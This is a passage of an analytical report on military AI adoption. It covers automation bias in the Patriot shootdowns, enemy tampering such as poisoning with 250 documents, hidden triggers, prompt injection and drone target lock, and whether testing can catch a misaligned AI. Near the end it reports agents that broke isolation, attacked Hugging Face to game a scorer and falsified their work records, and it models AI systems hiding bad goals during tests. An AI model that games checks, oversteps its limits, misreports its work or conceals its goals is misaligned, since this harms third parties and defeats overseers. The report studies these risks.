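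The plan combines the civilian pressure Posen described with the new careers Rosen described. It also leaves the services a larger role than the reconnaissance office did in the 1990s. Greenberg Traurig expects them to keep most of the procurement money. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command. The Army has already ordered more careers in robotics and wants to field autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal 2028.

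MeriTalk reports that Project Agincourt's leaders promise they "will not replace one bureaucracy with another". But their plan still depends heavily on Hegseth's support, and the reconnaissance office did not last long after its patrons left. Rosen's theory suggests watching whether the new robotics officers reach the top ranks, which will take many years.

### Software that replaces no pilot

Resistance to drones was most clearly tied to safety among the troops who would bear the consequences of a drone's mistakes. Those troops had little say in what the services bought. Senior officers had more, and they often judged drones by how they would affect missions, budgets and rivals. For those reasons the Navy was slow to accept a strike drone, while the Air Force hurried to take over the unfinished Predator from the Army. Concern for status is therefore an unreliable brake, since it can lead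 officers to adopt a machine as easily as to oppose it.

The corps commander's target-finder would probably meet less of this resistance than drones did. It replaces no pilots and finds more targets for artillery and aircraft, so the services have reason to welcome it. Intelligence analysts might object to losing work, but they do not run the Army as pilots run the Air Force. A controller on the ground would still talk to a human pilot and might not know that software had proposed the target.

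Concern for safety could still slow the adoption of AI if people can see the danger. Controllers knew that a drone's camera showed its pilot only a small part of the battlefield. But an officer reading a list of genuine targets would have nothing to warn him that the software had put the enemy's headquarters near the bottom.

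## Do soldiers distrust machines once they use them?

Soldiers who say in a survey that they are wary of a machine may still rely on it once it is working and they are busy. Accidents and experiments suggest that soldiers tend to rely on automation too heavily after a long run of success, and to distrust it after an error they can see. Training can make crews more careful, but it has also made some of them too trusting.

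### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. An officer shows it when she approves a strike on a bus because the software has labelled it a rocket launcher, or when she ignores a real launcher because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people are more prone to algorithm aversion after they have seen a machine fail, even if it is normally very reliable.

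Time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely, because checking takes effort people cannot spare. A machine's good performance does too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The corps commander's staff would therefore probably check a target-finder less closely if it was right 99% of the time than if its accuracy varied. High stakes and confidence in one's own skill make automation bias less likely.

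### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew, so the Army at first told crews not to use that mode. It changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles were so fast.

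Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, says success in that war made the Army complacent. It cut training and taught crews to trust the system without question. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on it.

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet. Its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Friendly aircraft normally answer a coded radio query. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that the British ultimately blamed a fault in the equipment the Tornado used to answer it. The crew would therefore have seen a missile approaching their radar, probably with no reply to identify it as friendly. They shot the jet down and killed both airmen.

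Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the software could choose a target but not fire at it. In early April this arrangement failed:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the software classified it as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a launch.
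3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot. The first available launcher fired.
4. As the interceptor neared its target, it switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. They had very little time to find out. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

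The standby order was a reasonable response to the first shootdown, and it put a person between the software and the weapon. But it worked only while that person remembered which mode the machine was in, and a single ambiguous command undid it.

Others quickly lost trust in the Patriot. The National Interest reports that when its radar locked on to allied pilots, they released chaff to confuse it, manoeuvred hard and called frantically for the battery to break off. A US jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. By then, 2 of the war's 11 Patriot engagements had hit friendly aircraft, and no Patriot fired again in that war.

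In this case an armed force did take power back from a machine in wartime, but the decision came from the Air Force, whose own pilots were in danger, rather than from the crews who used the Patriot. The decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. It did little harm because there were no more ballistic missiles to stop, which Hawley considers lucky.

The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

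### The Vincennes

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

The airliner's loss is not a clear case of distrust, however. The official US investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. If they thought they were reporting what the system showed, they misread it rather than overruled it. More scepticism about the machine would not have saved the airliner, though it might have saved the Tornado.

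### What the experiments found

In a study published in final form in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

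Participants with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, since people learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn where it fails. Participants who got none of the practice pictures right also changed their answers more often, over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

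These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than error. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8% of cadets' responses and 18% of civilians' responses followed it, after adjusting for skill at the task and background in AI.

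The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets each completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The study's total is 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer would be counted as averse to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the refusals.

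The cadets also responded to testing, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. The civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and an army would want it if its tests were good. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the testing label was no guide to its accuracy. If a misaligned AI passed its tests, officers trained to respect test results might follow it more readily than untrained people would.

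### What senior officers say

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) compares their reactions to different uses of AI with those of a baseline group that read no details about its use. Compared with the baseline, trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight.

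But officers' support for a system did not always match their trust in it. Their support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than the baseline group's, although they did not trust it to the same degree. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would not choose. If so, distrust is a weak brake, because an officer can doubt a system and still support it.

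*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which officers rated imaginary systems that varied in nine ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted the system made no clear difference to trust.

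The officers favored some systems over others but were not hostile to them, since even full autonomy scored above the midpoint. Lushenko told them how precise each system was and how many civilians it killed, but the corps commander would have to judge her target-finder before she knew either.

### Why a human approver may add little

An officer who must approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift has about 43 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that approving so many in a day is rubber-stamping. Software also lets an army employ fewer people who could check it. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

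More time would not always help officers check the software's conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI safety audits, says in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a person could not sift through the thousands of data points behind some conclusions. Officers can look at a picture and notice that a "launcher" is an ambulance, but they cannot easily tell whether the software has weighed hundreds of intercepted calls correctly, or what it has left off the list.

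Refusing a recommendation can also make the officer look bad. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. She catches 16 of them but also rejects 49 of the 980 good ones (5%), so three-quarters of her refusals are errors. If better software cuts the wrong targets to two, she catches one or two and still rejects about 50 good ones, so about 97% of her refusals are errors. Her commander could reasonably conclude that she is mostly helping the enemy escape, even if the mistake she caught would have killed a hundred civilians.

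A weapon's operating mode also affects who takes the blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. An operator who does nothing holds fire in semi-automatic mode but lets the machine shoot in automatic mode, so automatic mode makes it easier to go along with the machine. Even so, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot's tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

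American air defences were already required to be under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the term and that the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used the systems. In his experience, officials were satisfied if someone was sitting at the controls.

### Can training and design help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures came from poor training and design, both of which an army can improve. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not prove that training made the difference, since the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Also, nobody in either group was tired or under fire.

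Hawley shares some of this hope. He accepts that a massed missile attack can require near-autonomous defence, and wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to doubt the system. He points to nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers' flight decks as places where people stay wary for long periods. But he also thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are bad at watching for rare failures.

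Interface design may help more than urging users to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage users to question a machine's output and verify it independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An interface could ask an officer to identify a vehicle before showing her the software's answer. Both aircraft experiments used this order, so they may understate automation bias in systems that show the recommendation first.

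This would help the corps commander recognise an ambulance, but not a badly ranked list. To catch a bad ranking, she could have a few analysts draw up their own list on some days without seeing the software's, and then compare the two. But she would need to keep analysts whose work the software was supposed to replace, and they would be hard to spare in a war that was going badly.

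## Does fear of enemy tampering make armies withhold authority from AI?

There is little evidence that fear of enemy tampering makes armed forces withhold authority from AI. If they kept power from every AI that an enemy might corrupt, they would restrain misaligned systems too. Armed forces do expect tampering, so they encrypt their radios, guard their code and assume that an enemy will take apart any weapon it captures. An officer may trust a target-finder because it has done well for six months, but an enemy has had the same six months to learn how to deceive it. Fear of tampering has led the Pentagon to fund research and demand safeguards, but radio jamming, the most familiar form of interference, has encouraged armies to give weapons more autonomy.

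### How an enemy can interfere with an AI

The main attacks differ in how they work and in how close the attacker has to get to the system.

| Attack | How it works | Access the attacker needs | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed navigation | False satellite signals make a drone misjudge its position | A transmitter within range | Encrypted signals, motion sensors, matching camera images to stored maps |
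| Altered inputs | Paint, patches or decoys make software mislabel what it sees | Control of something in the sensor's view | Several kinds of sensor, training on altered examples |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt examples teach a model bad behaviour | A way to add to or change the training data | Filtering the data and recording where it came from |
| Hidden triggers | A model behaves normally until it meets a chosen word or pattern | The training data or the model itself | Searching for triggers, further training on clean data |
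| Malicious instructions | Text in a document makes a language model act against its users | A message or web page that the model will read | Limited permissions, human approval of actions |
| Compromised suppliers | Someone plants a fault in a part, program or model before delivery | A job at the supplier, or a break-in | Vetting, records of origin, independent tests |

An attacker can use spoofed signals or altered objects to mislead a machine through its sensors, without access to its software. In 2019, DARPA described how visual changes that would not have confused a human driver led a self-driving car's software to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

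Language models have a further weakness, because they receive both their users' orders and the material they read as text. The corps commander's target-finder reads intercepted messages and social media posts, so an enemy could plant a sentence that the model takes for an instruction. Developers train models to ignore such sentences, but this is unreliable. It is safer to limit what the model can do if it is fooled.

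Tampering also undermines the statistics that testers rely on, because a clean test record is evidence of a low failure rate only if the trials resemble the munition's later use. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the seeker can paint it on all of its own launchers. The munition might then fail almost every time, even though the testers made no mistakes.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA used its 2019 example to introduce a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, while new attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model. The programme looked for defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers produced a virtual testbed for comparing defences, a toolbox for attacking and protecting models, and a set of pictures for studying printed patches that confuse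 object detectors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Testers can use such tools to find and measure weaknesses, but not to show that a model has none left.

Most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* describes a later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, to study how they work outside the laboratory. DARPA says there that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown".

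DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the team is due to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic conditions during a four-stage, 24-month programme. The team has to consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft has ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers are told about each system to see how much inside knowledge matters, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

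The programme's results could support either caution or confidence. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory might not work on a vehicle moving through dust, but several weak attacks might succeed together. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme runs for 24 months, so it could hardly finish before May 2027. The Pentagon adopted its strategy for introducing AI faster well before then, in January 2026. If officials had treated an unknown risk of tampering as a reason to withhold authority, they would have waited for the results.

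### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute have measured how much training data an attacker must control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe an experiment that worked like this:

1. They trained language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).
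2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.
3. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.
4. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

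The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker might struggle to publish that many without anyone noticing, but one person could publish 250.

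In fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless it saw a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models refused correctly and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks. They would have passed an acceptance test that did not include the trigger.

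The experiment does not show that someone could sabotage a military model with 250 web pages. Teaching a model to leave one kind of vehicle off a target list might take many more documents than teaching it a simple behaviour like producing gibberish. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's frontier models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the triggers would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model, and in some of their runs, further training on clean data gradually weakened the triggers. They point out that the attacker has to move first, which lets the defender inspect both the data and the finished model.

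But the result undermines the assumption that a large amount of training data dilutes the poison. This matters to armed forces because NSPM-11 directs US agencies to draw on commercial and open-source models. Developers train these models largely on public web pages, which the Army cannot guard the way it can guard its own pictures of rocket launchers.

### Has the fear kept authority from any AI?

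The US DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current Directive 3000.09, requires designers to match a weapon's protections against tampering to the harm an intruder could cause with it. Any AI in the weapon must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Substantially different enemy countermeasures are one of the changes that can send a modified weapon back to senior review.

Suppose the enemy starts painting its launchers in a pattern that fools the Army's loitering munition. The Army might have to repeat that senior review if it modified the munition to cope with the paint. The new paint alone would not require a review, though the Army would still have to monitor whether changed conditions called for more tests. These rules make autonomous weapons slower and more expensive to obtain, but they do not limit how much a well-protected weapon may do.

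The Pentagon has set clearer limits on what information an outside AI may receive. Under its September 2026 instruction on software, staff may not enter non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk. Suppliers must also guarantee that they will not use government data to train outside models. These limits came from concern about security, but an approved model on the Pentagon's own network may still see the information, so they restrict where an AI runs more than how much power it has.

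NSPM-11 takes a similar approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the ban on outsiders disabling or altering military AI immediately after the order to update Directive 3000.09. The administration wants to adopt more of these systems and to control who can interfere with them.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must be confident it will deliver "violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That condition would cover a hacked system as well as a faulty or misaligned one. He did not say what evidence would satisfy him.

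In his June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned about hastily fielded weapons. His warning rests on the argument that an enemy who wanted US forces out of an allied country would have a reason to make an American weapon kill allied soldiers or local civilians, so that the host government would close its bases or airspace to US forces. The enemy could also choose the time and place, so a fault that testers considered rare might appear where it would do the most political damage.

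Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy plans of this kind. His question covered targeting recommendations from decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to the commander's target-finder even though Directive 3000.09 does not. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory or passing through it. He cited no case in which an enemy had triggered such an incident, and he asked for safeguards rather than a ban.

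There is little public evidence that any army has had a working autonomous weapon and denied it authority mainly because an enemy might corrupt it. Armies may keep some cases secret, since disclosing them could show enemies how to fool their weapons. Ukraine's limited use of easily jammed American drones is not a good example, because the drones were already failing.

### How jamming rewards autonomy

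Jamming is most damaging to a drone that depends on its operator. If the radio link fails, the operator can no longer see through the camera or steer, and the drone usually misses. One remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The article draws on an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. The function works in three steps:

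1. The operator sees a target on the drone's video and marks it.
2. Software follows the target in the picture and corrects the drone's course.
3. If the link drops, the drone carries on towards the marked target.

Zhluktenko finds this useful because operators often lose the signal just before impact. Jamming is one cause. A steep dive can also break the connection of the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Ukrainian companies also sell the function as an add-on. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, for example, fits various kinds of drone.

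The number of drones with target lock is uncertain. Zhluktenko spoke of "many", and Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of the same interview, refers to a growing number. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) likewise describes drones that people still fly by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch.

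A made-up example shows why commanders want target lock. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them in the final seconds. If all 60 miss and the rest hit, the army gets 40 hits. If target lock brings three-quarters of the 60 to their targets, it gets 85. Under a rule that a person must control each drone until impact, the army would lose more than half of those 85 hits.

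Target lock transfers only a little power, since a person still chooses the target and the drone remains semi-autonomous. But the enemy can start jamming further from the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds. If it loses its link three kilometres from the target, it flies alone for nearly two minutes, and by then the tank may have moved and another vehicle may have taken its place.

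The next step is to let the drone find the target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for the target and identifies it on its own. Under the US definition, that could be an autonomous weapon, much like the munition that searches for launchers inside a box on a map. But troops may see it as a modest improvement on target lock that solves the same problem.

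Ukraine has described something close to this in its own operations. In June 2025 it smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when they detected their targets. Russia has the same incentive because Ukraine jams its drones too, and CSIS reports that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the use of AI-guided drones was still increasing by October 2026 and discusses whether jamming is losing its effect.

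American planners also cite the enemy as a reason for more autonomy. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV.

Armies can respond to jamming without making drones fully autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that receive commands through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, though the cable limits their range and can snag. The expert quoted by UNN expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Zhluktenko says that all the systems now in use keep a meaningful human role, especially in choosing targets. These are signs of restraint, but the expert's 200-kilometre example is about error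 in general, whether or not an enemy contributes to it.

Giving a drone more autonomy also exposes it to other kinds of tampering. A drone that can keep working despite jamming depends on its camera, which a decoy can fool. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares the camera's images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. An operator watching the video might notice that a launcher was made of plywood, but an enemy who jammed the link and then put out decoys would cut the operator off.

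Armies have accepted this exchange partly because one danger is easier to see than the other. Jamming defeats drones every day, and any unit can count the drones it loses. Nobody yet knows how well the subtler attacks on AI work in battle, which is why DARPA started SABER. A commander would need unusual discipline to give up hits today because of a weakness the enemy might never find.

### Would the same defences stop a misaligned AI?

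Some protections against tampering work regardless of why an AI misbehaves. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The commander could let her target-finder read sensor feeds but give it no way to send orders to the artillery, change its own software or reach an outside network. Those limits would restrict a misaligned model as much as a poisoned one. They would also make the target-finder less useful, so the staff would probably press her to relax them.

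Records of origin, known as provenance, also help in part. Investigators could use the records that the September 2026 instruction requires to trace which AI wrote a program that behaved strangely. But provenance shows only where a model came from, so an honest company can deliver a misaligned model with perfect records.

Much of the older security policy is based on the assumption that danger comes from outside. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on protecting its supply chain aimed to prevent sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", Inside Defense reported. The current version, DoD (2024), has the broader stated purpose of minimising supply-chain and engineering risks. But a check for hostile suppliers would not catch a model that learned the wrong objective even though a loyal American company trained it on clean data. The formal label of supply-chain risk, which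 Hegseth sought to apply to Anthropic, is also meant for sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to AP.

A poisoned model may also be easier to repair than a misaligned one. If engineers discover that someone has poisoned a model, they can remove the bad documents and retrain it, or go back to a version from before the attack. A model that became misaligned without anyone corrupting it may have no good version to go back to. Anti-tamper protections could even make matters worse, because the same measures that stop intruders from altering a model's objective would also protect a bad objective.

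Cutting a weapon off from outside signals creates a similar conflict. A loitering munition that accepts no commands after launch is hard to hijack, but its operators cannot call it back if it starts attacking the wrong targets. A run-time monitor needs no link, so it could still limit the attack's time and area, but nobody could correct the munition's choice of target.

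## Could military testing detect an AI with the wrong goals?

Military testers could probably detect an AI whose wrong goals show in its everyday behaviour, if they measured the right things. They would be much less likely to detect one that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over. Even a long clean record would then be weak evidence that the AI had the right goals, and the armed forces lack most of the access and skills they would need to investigate its goals in any other way.

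### Faults, wrong goals and concealment

A faulty target-finder makes mistakes about as often in trials as in war, provided conditions are similar. If it mistakes one ambulance in 200 for a rocket launcher, testers who run enough trials will see the error, and engineers can then look for its cause.

A system that has learned the wrong goal may not hide anything either. The imagined target-finder that puts easily confirmed targets first would do so in every trial. Testers who counted only correct identifications would miss this, but they could catch it by also recording where the system ranked the enemy's headquarters.

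Testers might even be able to tell a wrong goal from ordinary error. Suppose they know where the headquarters should rank in ten exercises, and the software ranks it too low every time. If the software were equally likely to rank it too high or too low, this would happen with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The testers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a sensor that detects headquarters poorly, but they would know that something was biasing the ranking.

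Deliberate concealment is harder to catch. A capable system might work out that its developers would retrain or withdraw it if they saw its goal, and so behave as they wanted while they were watching. To do this, it must also be able to tell a test from real use, and its goal must give it a reason to reach real use unchanged. Better scoring would not expose the system, because it would do nothing wrong during the test. It would behave like a system in which an enemy had planted a hidden trigger, except that nobody planted this one and it could be something as general as the absence of testers.

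### What 300 clean trials would show

Suppose the corps commander thinks there is a 10% chance that her target-finder is misaligned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a clean test record should reassure her. Let m be the initial chance of misalignment and r the chance that a misaligned system visibly misbehaves in any one trial. After n clean trials, the chance that it is misaligned is:

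m(1 − r)^n / [m(1 − r)^n + (1 − m)]

If a misaligned system would misbehave in 1% of trials, it has about a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without misbehaving. The formula then gives 0.0049 / 0.9049, or about 0.5%. The commander's estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned falls from one in ten to about one in 200.

Now suppose that a misaligned system would recognise 99% of the trials as tests and behave perfectly in those. It would misbehave in 1% of the rest, or one trial in 10,000 overall. It would have a 97% chance of passing all 300 trials, so passing them would reduce the chance that a system is misaligned only to about 9.7%. The table shows intermediate cases.

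| Share of trials the system recognises | Chance of misalignment after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 50% | 2.4% | About 600 |
| 90% | 7.6% | About 3,000 |
| 99% | 9.7% | About 30,000 |
| All | 10% | No number is enough |

By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but only for missions that the system cannot tell apart from those trials. If the commander's staff used the system 300 times a month in war, and it mistook none of those uses for a test, a 1% failure rate would mean about three failures a month.

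The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 10% and the 1% are illustrations, since nobody knows the true figures for any real system.
- An aligned system never misbehaves in the way testers are looking for. In practice a malfunction can look like misalignment, so a single bad trial would not settle the matter.
- The trials are independent, and a misaligned system misbehaves at a steady rate whenever it does not recognise a test.
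- Testers notice every time it misbehaves.

The last assumption matters more than it may seem. If the system recognised no tests but testers noticed only one misbehaviour in ten, 300 clean trials would again leave the chance at 7.6%. Scoring that poor does as much damage as a system that recognises 90% of its tests but, unlike test recognition, it is something an army can improve.

Testing is probably easiest if a system misbehaves at a steady rate. But a system might misbehave only when it had something to gain, for instance when staff first connected it to an artillery network. In that case, no number of trials without the connection would reveal the danger.

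The starting figure also matters most when the tests are weakest. If the commander had begun by putting the chance of misalignment at 50%, 300 clean trials of a system that could recognise 99% of them as tests would lower her estimate only to about 49%. The trials therefore could not settle an argument between her and a contractor who had started at 1%.

### Do models recognise tests?

Some models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In 2025 they also found that models took covert actions less often when they were aware of being tested, which suggests that awareness can make test results look better than they should.

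Taken at face value, a rate of 20.6% would still leave a test useful. If the commander's system recognised that share of its trials as tests, 300 clean trials would cut the estimated chance that it is misaligned from 10% to about 1%. The rate's rise during training is more worrying than the rate itself, because it suggests developers can produce evaluation awareness without trying to. Researchers also rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so they may miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

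Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model has bad intent either. Many staged scenarios look staged, and an intelligent model may remark on this and then behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Soldiers on exercise know that the enemy is pretending, and few people would call them deceitful. But an exercise doesn't prove how soldiers will behave under fire, and a test that a model recognises doesn't prove how it will behave in real use.

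### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, misbehaved during a test, apparently in order to pass it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well they could exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

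Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their work, and some of them looked for ways to alter those records. The scorer did not read them, but METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. A tester who used such a record to find out what an agent had done could therefore be relying partly on the agent's own account.

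Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful for doing so. On the reader's account, an agent would have less reason to misbehave where nobody was scoring it, but armies score their software too. An agent that worked for the score would be dangerous wherever a higher score did not serve the commander's purpose.

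### Would a weapons test have caught it?

A weapons test would probably not have looked for most of this behaviour. Operational testers measure things like targets found and time taken. If an agent had fooled the scorer, those figures would have improved. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes the incident well, but it applies only to weapons. The Pentagon's most detailed manual on testing AI leaves out generative AI, the kind of model involved here.

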